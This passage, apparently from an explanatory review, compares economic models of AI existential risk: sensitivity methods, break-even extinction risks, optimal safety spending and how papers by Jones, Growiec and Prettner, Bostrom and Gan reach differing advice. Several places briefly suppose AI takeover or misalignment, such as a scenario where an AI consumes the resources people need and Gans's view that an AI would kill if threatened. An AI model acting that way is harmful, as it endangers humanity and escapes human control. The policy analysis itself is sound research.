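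where Y is the outcome and x is one input. It is the share of the variance in the outcome that would disappear, on average, if we learned x and nothing else.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in computing power or human researchers. In his model, this requires that the share of research tasks AI can do and the output per unit of computing power both rise fast enough. He takes 200,000 draws of six inputs, and both conditions hold in 49 percent of them.

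Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether the acceleration happens. Learning the growth of research staff would remove 11 percent, and no other single input would remove more than 2 percent. Learning all five inputs other than efficiency progress would remove 24 percent. The remaining 31 percent comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs, which changing one input at a time would miss.

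Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. The ranking also depends on those ranges. Efficiency comes first partly because published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

Jones doesn't report such a ranking, but we can compute one from his ranges. The value of the first dollar of safety spending is a product of inputs, so its logarithm is a sum. Effectiveness accounts for 43 percent of the variance in that logarithm, and the extinction risk and the mitigable share account for 27 percent each. The value of life and the timing together account for less than 4 percent. Curvature, discounting and future people account for none, because Jones never varies them.

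This omission matters little for curvature. With the central inputs, spending is 18.0 percent of GDP at γ = 1 and 14.2 percent at γ = 3, because Jones fixes the value of life in money. It matters more for future people, since counting them more than doubles mean spending. The shares can also stay the same when an important change is made to an input's range. Raising the cap on the risk from 2 to 10 percent multiplies every draw of the risk by five, which leaves all the shares unchanged but raises mean spending from 8.1 to 20.7 percent of GDP.

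Variance is also a poor summary when a few extreme outcomes matter most. Borgonovo's delta compares the whole distribution of outcomes before and after one input becomes known. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to nine AI-assisted attack scenarios and finds that the four risk factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty. This ranking therefore gives little guidance on what to study first.

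### The value of information

Research on an input is useful to a planner only if the findings could change the decision. The value of learning everything is

E[max W(a, θ)] − max E[W(a, θ)],

where W is welfare, a is the action and θ stands for the unknown inputs. The planner chooses after learning θ in the left-hand term and before learning it in the right-hand one. Lemoine and Rudik point out that this is a proper use for Monte Carlo runs, because averaging the welfare from each run's best choice gives the left-hand term.

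The reference planner accepts or refuses AI once and for all, and has a welfare of 325 without it. Suppose AI brings growth of either 5 or 30 percent and a one-time extinction risk of either 2 or 8 percent, with even odds in each case. Without further information, the planner narrowly refuses AI, because expected welfare with it is 324.2.

| What the planner learns before deciding | Gain in expected welfare, years of consumption |
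|---|---|
| The growth rate | 2.3 |
| The risk | 4.7 |
| Both | 4.7 |

Once the planner knows the risk, learning the growth rate is worth nothing, because the planner adopts at a risk of 2 percent and refuses at 8 percent whatever the growth rate. Sobol indices would therefore attribute all of the variance in whether adoption is the right choice to the risk and none to growth. But if nobody can find out the risk, learning the growth rate is worth 2.3 years of consumption per person, because the planner would adopt if growth turned out to be 30 percent.

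The method has the same weakness as the simulations, because someone has to choose the probabilities. It is most useful for comparing research projects. For example, a better estimate of growth with AI would be of little use to a planner who is sure that the risk is at least 10 percent, because that planner would refuse AI at any growth rate.

### Planning without trusted odds

Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, asks whether the planner should use a single probability distribution. He suggests a planner who considers a set of distributions and picks the action with the best worst case across them. The slides discuss Jones's 2025 paper, so their 2023 date must be wrong.

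Planning for the worst case can produce odd advice. If only the risk is uncertain, and it lies between zero and 2 percent, the worst case is 2 percent and the planner spends 23.2 percent of GDP under Jones's equation. If the effectiveness of spending is uncertain too, the worst case is that the money achieves nothing, so the planner spends nothing. Gan's worst-case guarantees avoid this only because he assumes that a regulator can rule out very unproductive safety research.

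In his paper on dividing a lab's compute, Gan instead uses regret, which is how much worse a rule does than the best rule for the actual world. He considers 13 versions of safety technology, three of which combine several pessimistic assumptions, and picks the fixed rule with the smallest worst-case regret. A world where safety spending is useless has less influence under this approach, because the only regret there is the wasted money.

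Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also looks for one plan that does well across many possible worlds. Its simulations support spending faster than at present, though the Center concedes that its model handles other people's future research poorly.

### Averaging over hazard rates

Averaging an input before running the model can change the result even when the planner is not choosing a budget. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent a year. The chance of surviving 40 years is 96 percent in the first case and 47 percent in the second, or 71 percent on average. A modeller who uses the average hazard of 1 percent gets 67 percent.

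The difference grows with time. Over 200 years, the probability of survival is 42 percent with the uncertain hazard and 14 percent with the average one. Survival is evidence that the hazard is low, so after humanity survives 40 years, the probability of the low hazard should rise from one half to two thirds.

The run-time planner, who chooses how many years to use AI, should therefore replace δ in the rule v(c) = g/δ. The right figure is the average of the possible hazards, weighted by the chance of having survived that long under each. It starts at 1 percent and falls towards 0.1. With growth of 10 percent, the years of AI use are:

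| | Log utility | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard known to be 1% | 40 | 4.5 |
| Average of the best run times | 470 | 13 |
| Best single run time under uncertainty | 940 | 4.9 |

The planner with log utility bets everything on the hazard being low and accepts an 80 percent chance of extinction. The planner with γ = 2 barely changes its plan, because the run ends before survival gives much evidence about the hazard. At γ = 2, averaging the best run times for each possible hazard gives a run that is far too long, whereas averaging the best budgets in Jones's spending model gave a budget that was too small.

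Forecasts of catastrophe are usually probabilities over a period, and a careful forecaster has already averaged over their uncertainty about the hazard. A 29 percent risk over 40 years converts to a constant hazard of 0.84 percent a year. A modeller who then draws random hazards around 0.84 percent counts the same uncertainty twice.

### Why γ can't simply be averaged

Welfare at γ = 1.01 and welfare at γ = 2 are in different units, so we can't simply treat γ like the other inputs, giving each value a probability and maximising average welfare. Multiplying a utility function by ten changes none of the choices it implies, but gives it ten times the weight in the average.

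Suppose the reference planner faces a 10 percent extinction risk from AI that raises growth to 10 percent, and considers γ = 1.01 and γ = 2 equally likely. To add the two welfare figures, the planner needs a common scale. If the planner assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same under both values of γ at today's consumption, adoption gains 135 units if γ is 1.01 and loses 17.5 if it is 2, so on average the planner should adopt. If the planner instead assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same at ten times today's consumption, the gain becomes 1,379 and the loss 1,750, so the planner should refuse.

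No observation can settle which scale is right, because both are consistent with every choice people make. Expressing both figures in money doesn't help, because that picks the scale at today's income. Even if economists learned exactly how γ varies between people, a planner adding up welfare would still have to decide how to compare people with different values of γ.

Keeping γ fixed, as Jones does in his simulations, avoids the problem but hides the disagreement over its value. Lashkari infers a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8, below every value Jones uses, from how the value of a statistical life rises with income. It is better to report the recommendation separately for each γ so readers can see where it changes.

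### What a good sensitivity report should contain

A reader should be able to find the following in any paper that recommends racing, pausing or spending:

- The range and source of every input, including inputs the modeller kept fixed, with guesses labelled as guesses.
- A map of the two or three inputs that flip the recommendation, with published forecasts marked on it so that readers can find their own position.
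- The best single choice under uncertainty. If the paper also gives an average of best choices, it should say that the planner in each run knew the answers.
- Results from at least one set of draws in which growth and danger rise together, and one in which the largest risks are the hardest to reduce.
- Separate results for each γ and for each structural assumption, such as whether the economy grows without AI. Averaging over them would hide the choices that matter most.
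- The value of learning each uncertain input, in the same units as the decision.
- A check of the headline result in ordinary money. Such a check exposes the mismatched units in Jones's equation, which 10 million simulations of the same equation could not reveal.

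## Why published models reach opposite recommendations

In Bostrom's simplest calculation, people alive today gain from launching superintelligence even at a 97 percent probability of catastrophe. In the baseline of *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner's planner rejects AI if the immediate risk of extinction is above 0.28 percent. Part of this gap is real disagreement, but economists also ask different questions, so some of their answers could be right at the same time.

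### Seven papers side by side

The table compares the question, the form of the risk and the recommendation in seven papers. Jones's literature reviews cite one of them, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, as a case for delay.

| Paper | Question | Form of the risk | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 2024 | Should society use AI, and for how long? | A yearly hazard in one model, a one-time risk in the other | Take great care if curvature is 2 or more; accept large risks if utility is logarithmic or AI lengthens lives |
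| Jones, 2025 | If somebody will build AI anyway, how much should society spend on safety? | One-time, about ten years away | At least 1% of GDP a year in most cases |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025 | Which pace of technology is safest? | State risk and transition risk | Some growth is typically safer than none, and the safest rate may be high |
| Growiec and Prettner, 2026 | How much risk is faster growth worth, and what would people pay to remove the risk? | Immediate, delayed or slowly mounting | Avoid transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe; spend far more on safety now |
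| Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024 | When should society adopt a technology with large benefits and large costs? | Costs that are hard to reverse | Delay can be best |
| Bostrom, 2026 | When should developers launch superintelligence? | One-time, falling as safety research advances | Move quickly to AI that matches people, then pause briefly |
| Gan, 2026 | Can a regulator limit both danger and delay? | A monthly hazard that rises with capability | Yes, if safety research is productive enough: do a year of it first |

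According to Jones's summary, Acemoglu and Lensman's result depends on whether society can undo the harm. The other six papers also differ in whose welfare counts, the baseline, curvature, and whether the planner can buy safety.

| Paper | Whose welfare counts | Baseline | Curvature | Can the planner buy safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 2024 | People alive now and later, discounted | 2% growth and no other danger (break-even model) | 1 to 3 | No |
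| Jones, 2025 | People alive now | Somebody builds AI, with a 1% risk | 2 | Yes, with consumption |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025 | Mainly humanity's long-run survival | Existing technology is already dangerous | Above 1 | Yes, with consumption |
| Growiec and Prettner, 2026 | The average person in each year, discounted | 1.75% growth and no danger | 0.7 to 2, preferably 1.5 | Only by assumption: a payment removes the whole risk |
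| Bostrom, 2026 | People alive now | People die of ageing and other ordinary causes | Applies to years of life | Yes, with time |
| Gan, 2026 | Nobody's directly; the regulator sets the limits | An 18-month takeoff with a 75% risk | None | Yes, with compute and time |

### Answers that can all hold at once

Jones describes the question in his 2025 paper as complementary to the one in his 2024 paper. He connects the two in the conclusion of the 2024 paper, where he suggests that it may be best to delay AI while safety work is still lowering the risk, and to apply his break-even calculation to whatever risk remains.

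A single planner could follow most of the advice in the first table. Suppose the reference planner puts the one-time risk at 10 percent and expects it to fall by 10 percent a year. If the planner controls the technology, they keep it switched off for at least seven years, until the risk is below the break-even level of 4.9 percent. If somebody else will launch it within the decade, the planner instead spends about 15.8 percent of GDP a year on safety (with the time units in Jones's equation matched). In both cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result supports welcoming faster progress in vaccines and clean energy.

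The gap between two figures for safety spending is also smaller than it looks, because they measure different things. In Jones's simulations, optimal spending averages 8 percent of GDP, for a risk of about 1 percent that the money only partly removes. Growiec and Prettner's log-utility planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, but that is the most the planner would give up for a guarantee that isn't available in practice.

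### Disagreements about facts

Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to models in which stagnation is perfectly safe, and their objection applies most to Jones's model and to Growiec and Prettner's. Growiec and Prettner reply in effect that the danger without AI is too small to matter much. They expect humanity to last at least a few hundred thousand years if only natural causes are counted, and they think nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by perhaps one or two orders of magnitude. Starting from 300,000 years, that gives a hazard of 0.003 to 0.03 percent a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts from 0.1 percent a year, which corresponds to an expected survival of about a thousand years.

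In the reference case, an AI that removed the smaller danger at once would justify accepting a risk of 5.0 to 6.3 percent, and one that removed the larger danger would justify accepting 9.6 percent. A planner who puts the risk from AI at 8 percent therefore needs to know which estimate of the danger is right, while one who puts it at 10 percent would refuse under both. Growiec and Prettner also think that transformative AI without a guarantee of alignment would cut humanity's expected lifespan to mere decades, and a planner who agrees with them has little reason to worry about the other dangers.

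The papers disagree more sharply about how long people would live with AI. Bostrom expects superintelligence largely to cure ageing, and Jones considers an AI that halves mortality. Growiec and Prettner leave longer lives out of their calculations, although they acknowledge that if AI reduced other dangers, that would favour the gamble whatever the other inputs were. Jones and Gan also differ by a factor of more than ten thousand on how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. Better evidence could in principle narrow all these disagreements.

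### Disagreements about values

*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for economists choosing research topics, names two classic disputes in welfare economics that bear on AI: how much to discount the future and how much a society should dislike inequality. It warns against simply adopting a favourite theory and suggests weighing several.

The choice of whose lives to count matters most for timing, where it can move the best launch date by decades. It matters less for the break-even risk, which rises only from 4.9 to 5.5 percent when the reference planner stops counting future generations.

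Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, argues that concern for people now alive is enough to justify much more spending on safety. When the units are matched, this claim holds in Jones's model at a 10 percent risk but not at 1 percent.

Growiec and Prettner also consider whether extinction is worse than the deaths that make it up. They note that evolution may have made people more averse to a danger that everyone shares than to an equal danger that strikes individuals separately, because the survivors of separate dangers can have children. They suggest that a higher discount rate can represent this extra aversion, but in their own results a higher rate doesn't reduce the tolerated risk, at least when the risk is immediate. With curvature of 1.5 and 30 percent growth, the planner tolerates a risk of 0.28 percent at discount rates of both 3 and 5 percent. A more direct method is to make the loss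 from extinction larger. If the reference planner counts extinction as twice as bad as the loss of everyone's welfare, the break-even risk halves to about 2.5 percent.

People who agree that AI should serve human welfare may still disagree about how to weigh different people's welfare. Growiec and Prettner compare three rules. An AI that maximises total welfare might create an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. One that maximises average welfare would prefer a small population. One that maximises the welfare of the worst-off person would redistribute until everyone had the same. Many people could fare badly under an AI that faithfully follows a rule they reject.

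### A ladder of break-even risks

The following table changes one assumption of the reference case at a time and orders the results by break-even risk. The last two columns show the advice for planners who put the risk of extinction at 5 or 10 percent. These figures are the two medians from the AI Impacts surveys, which also cover permanent disempowerment.

| Change to the reference case | Break-even risk | Risk of 5% | Risk of 10% |
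|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises growth only to 3% | 1.5% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Curvature of 3 | 1.9% | Refuse | Refuse |
| The growth boost starts in 20 years | 2.3% | Refuse | Refuse |
| A year of life is worth 10.8 years of consumption | 2.9% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Growth without AI is 3% | 3.4% | Refuse | Refuse |
| **None** | **4.9%** | **Refuse, narrowly** | **Refuse** |
| Only people now alive count | 5.5% | Adopt | Refuse |
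| AI raises growth to 30% | 6.3% | Adopt | Refuse |
| AI brings infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | Adopt | Refuse |
| Growth without AI is 1% | 7.3% | Adopt | Refuse |
| AI removes other dangers of 0.1% a year | 9.6% | Adopt | Refuse |
| AI cuts mortality from 1% to 0.9% | 9.7% | Adopt | Refuse |
| Curvature of 1.5 | 10.3% | Adopt | Adopt, narrowly |
| No growth without AI | 12.2% | Adopt | Adopt |
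| A year of life is worth 1.5 years of consumption | 14% | Adopt | Adopt |
| Curvature of 1.2 | 20% | Adopt | Adopt |
| AI halves mortality | 29% | Adopt | Adopt |
| Curvature of 1.01 | 35% | Adopt | Adopt |

At a 5 percent risk, the reference planner is so close to indifferent that any change in AI's favour reverses the advice. At 10 percent, only the curvature of utility, the value of life, mortality, and growth without AI can each reverse it alone. Faster growth with AI cannot reverse it, because even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1 percent. Disagreement over whether AI will bring growth of 10 or 30 percent therefore does not explain why Jones and Bostrom give different advice.

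Of the four, immediate and permanent stagnation is the hardest to defend. Evidence on the other three is thin or contested, although most estimates of curvature are below the reference value of 2.

The effects of two changes can cancel out. A planner with curvature of 1.5 who expects AI to raise growth only to 5 percent has a break-even risk of 6.3 percent, and so again refuses AI at a 10 percent risk. The effect of halved mortality is much harder to cancel. Combined with any one of the five changes above the reference row, it still gives a break-even risk of 26 to 28 percent, so a planner who expects that health gain adopts AI at a 10 percent risk even with slow growth or high curvature.

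### What would reverse each conclusion

For each paper, the next table gives a small change that would reverse its main advice. "Small" is partly a judgment, because nobody can say whether a change in values is larger than a change in the death rate. For the papers on whether or when to launch, the comparison assumes a 10 percent risk, which falls by 10 percent a year in Bostrom's case.

| Paper | Change | Result |
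|---|---|---|
| Jones, 2024, with curvature of 2 | AI cuts yearly mortality from 1% to 0.89% | The planner adopts |
| Jones, 2025 | Spending and the value of life use the same time unit | The planner spends nothing on a 1% risk |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025 | All the danger comes from new technology | Zero growth is safest |
| Growiec and Prettner, 2026 | AI cuts yearly mortality from 1% to 0.7% | The planner adopts |
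| Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024 | Society can undo the costs | Irreversibility no longer justifies delay |
| Bostrom, 2026 | Only humanity's survival counts | The wait is 23 years instead of none |
| Gan, 2026 | Safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as his fitted value | No rule can limit both danger and delay |

Growiec and Prettner warn against developing AI because their planner would accept an extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent, but this limit is fragile. If one of the three percentage points in their discount rate represents ordinary deaths, an AI that lowered yearly mortality from 1 to 0.7 percent would lower the discount rate to 2.7 percent, and the planner would accept an extinction risk of about 10 percent. If AI halved mortality, the limit would be about 17 percent. Log utility, which they consider less realistic, would raise it to 45 percent.

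Their case for spending more on safety holds up better, but one of its supporting figures is too high. They write that even at Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the danger, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year. That calculation takes an AI takeover as given and assumes a 1 percent chance of misalignment and a 1 percent chance of later failure, for a total risk of about 2 percent. LeCun's figure is below 0.01 percent, and their own illustration of his view gives the takeover only a one-in-200 chance. With that chance included, a planner with log utility, a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth gives up about 0.14 percent of consumption instead of 25 percent. That is still about $27 billion a year for the United States, far more than anyone spends on the problem now, but it is what the planner would pay to remove the risk, and money may not be able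 to remove it.

Jones's case for spending can still hold after the reversal. With matched units, the best budget is 8.3 percent of GDP a year for a ten-year risk of 5 percent, and 15.8 percent for a risk of 10 percent. Reading the survey medians as ten-year risks of extinction therefore gives a budget near or above his headline average of 8 percent, though for a different reason from the one he gives.

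Bostrom's result can also change even if future people are not counted. His advice to people alive today assumes that success would lengthen their lives enormously. If the risk is 10 percent now and falls at 10 percent a year, they would prefer to wait only if success added less than 40 years to an average remaining life of 40 years.

### The models in public debate

Jones's spending paper has drawn the most public attention. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times column, converts his 1 percent of GDP to about $300 billion a year. It compares this with an estimate by Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, that the world spent a little over $100 million in a year on reducing existential risk from AI. The column also mentions Jones's finding that spending makes no sense if the risk is low or mitigation is hopeless. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety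 remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, uses the paper to argue that funding is too low by a factor of more than a thousand (three orders of magnitude, or OOMs).

A commenter on that post, who had not read the paper, asked how much each dollar spent would reduce the risk. The paper's assumption about this is based on a guess. The commenter also feared that spending $100 billion a year badly might increase the danger, since many people who work on AI safety already accuse one another of making things worse. In Jones's equations, more spending never raises the risk. If there were a substantial chance that it did, the best budget could be zero even if the risk were high.

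Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's paper, accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk but doubts that his value of life describes how governments treat extinction. By her generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion since 2015 on defence against asteroids, and she guesses that this halved the risk of a devastating strike. That would lower the probability that an asteroid wipes out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000, saving about 4,000 lives on average. The implied value of a life is about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for the same ten-year horizon.

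At $0.75 million per life, Jones's planner would spend nothing on a 1 percent risk, and with matched units nothing on a 10 percent risk either. But people value their lives at more than that. Spread over 30 remaining years, $0.75 million is $25,000 per year of life, less than the $40,000 an American consumes in a year. Jones points out, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, that people should be willing to give up at least a year's consumption for a year of life, because without that year they would consume nothing.

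The asteroid budget is therefore probably better evidence of how governments behave than of how much people value life. Chevalier suggests that voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and that countries leave the cost to others because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. She expects the problem to be worse for AI, since a country that holds back also gives up income, and poorer countries have the most to gain from continuing. She also allows that people may actually consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, which is the opposite of the usual intuition.

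The economist Joshua Gans heard both papers at the same conference. In *I think we will be ok*, he argues that drastically slowing the development of superintelligent AI is the only known way to reduce its danger, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. In Jones's terms, he thinks ordinary safety spending achieves little. But AI's value also reassures him, because he reasons that a superintelligent AI would kill people only if it felt threatened, and that people won't threaten something so valuable to them.

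This addresses one account of the danger but not the main one in the models. In Growiec and Prettner's first scenario, the AI uses the energy and materials people need to live, without any hostility toward humans. Gans is more concerned about people who use weaker AI to do harm, a risk that Growiec and Prettner leave out of their calculations.

Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, reprinted the abstract of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper and added only "Self-recommending". The guide for economists is more cautious about the literature. It lists the question of when AI development should stop or continue as a starting point for new research, and cites Jones's 2024 paper beside it.

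### How much weight the authors give their numbers

Economists are often more cautious about their models' results than the people who quote them. Jones writes that his 2024 paper does not aim for an exact answer, since the answer depends on quantities that nobody can measure precisely. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a feature about that paper, he cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. He also wonders whose risk tolerance will determine the decision, since the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to take risks than the average person.

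Jones is more assertive about spending. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the published version of his paper, concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases it considers. Lashkari stressed the huge uncertainty about the inputs but still called the work "admirably bold" and argued that economists should not abandon important problems for lack of data. Bostrom tells readers not to fixate on his particular numbers, and Gan calls his magnitudes judgments.

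Growiec and Prettner give different impressions of how firm their results are. In their LessWrong summary of *The Economics of p(doom)*, they write that a rational person would devote "really massive" resources to safety. The paper's introduction calls the results robust to a wide variety of inputs, while its conclusion calls them extremely sensitive to risk aversion. Both descriptions are fair if the first refers to how much the planner would pay and the second to whether the planner would build AI at all. The curvature parameter partly measures people's willingness to shift consumption between years, and Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows whether this willingness has much to do with how much extinction risk humanity would accept.
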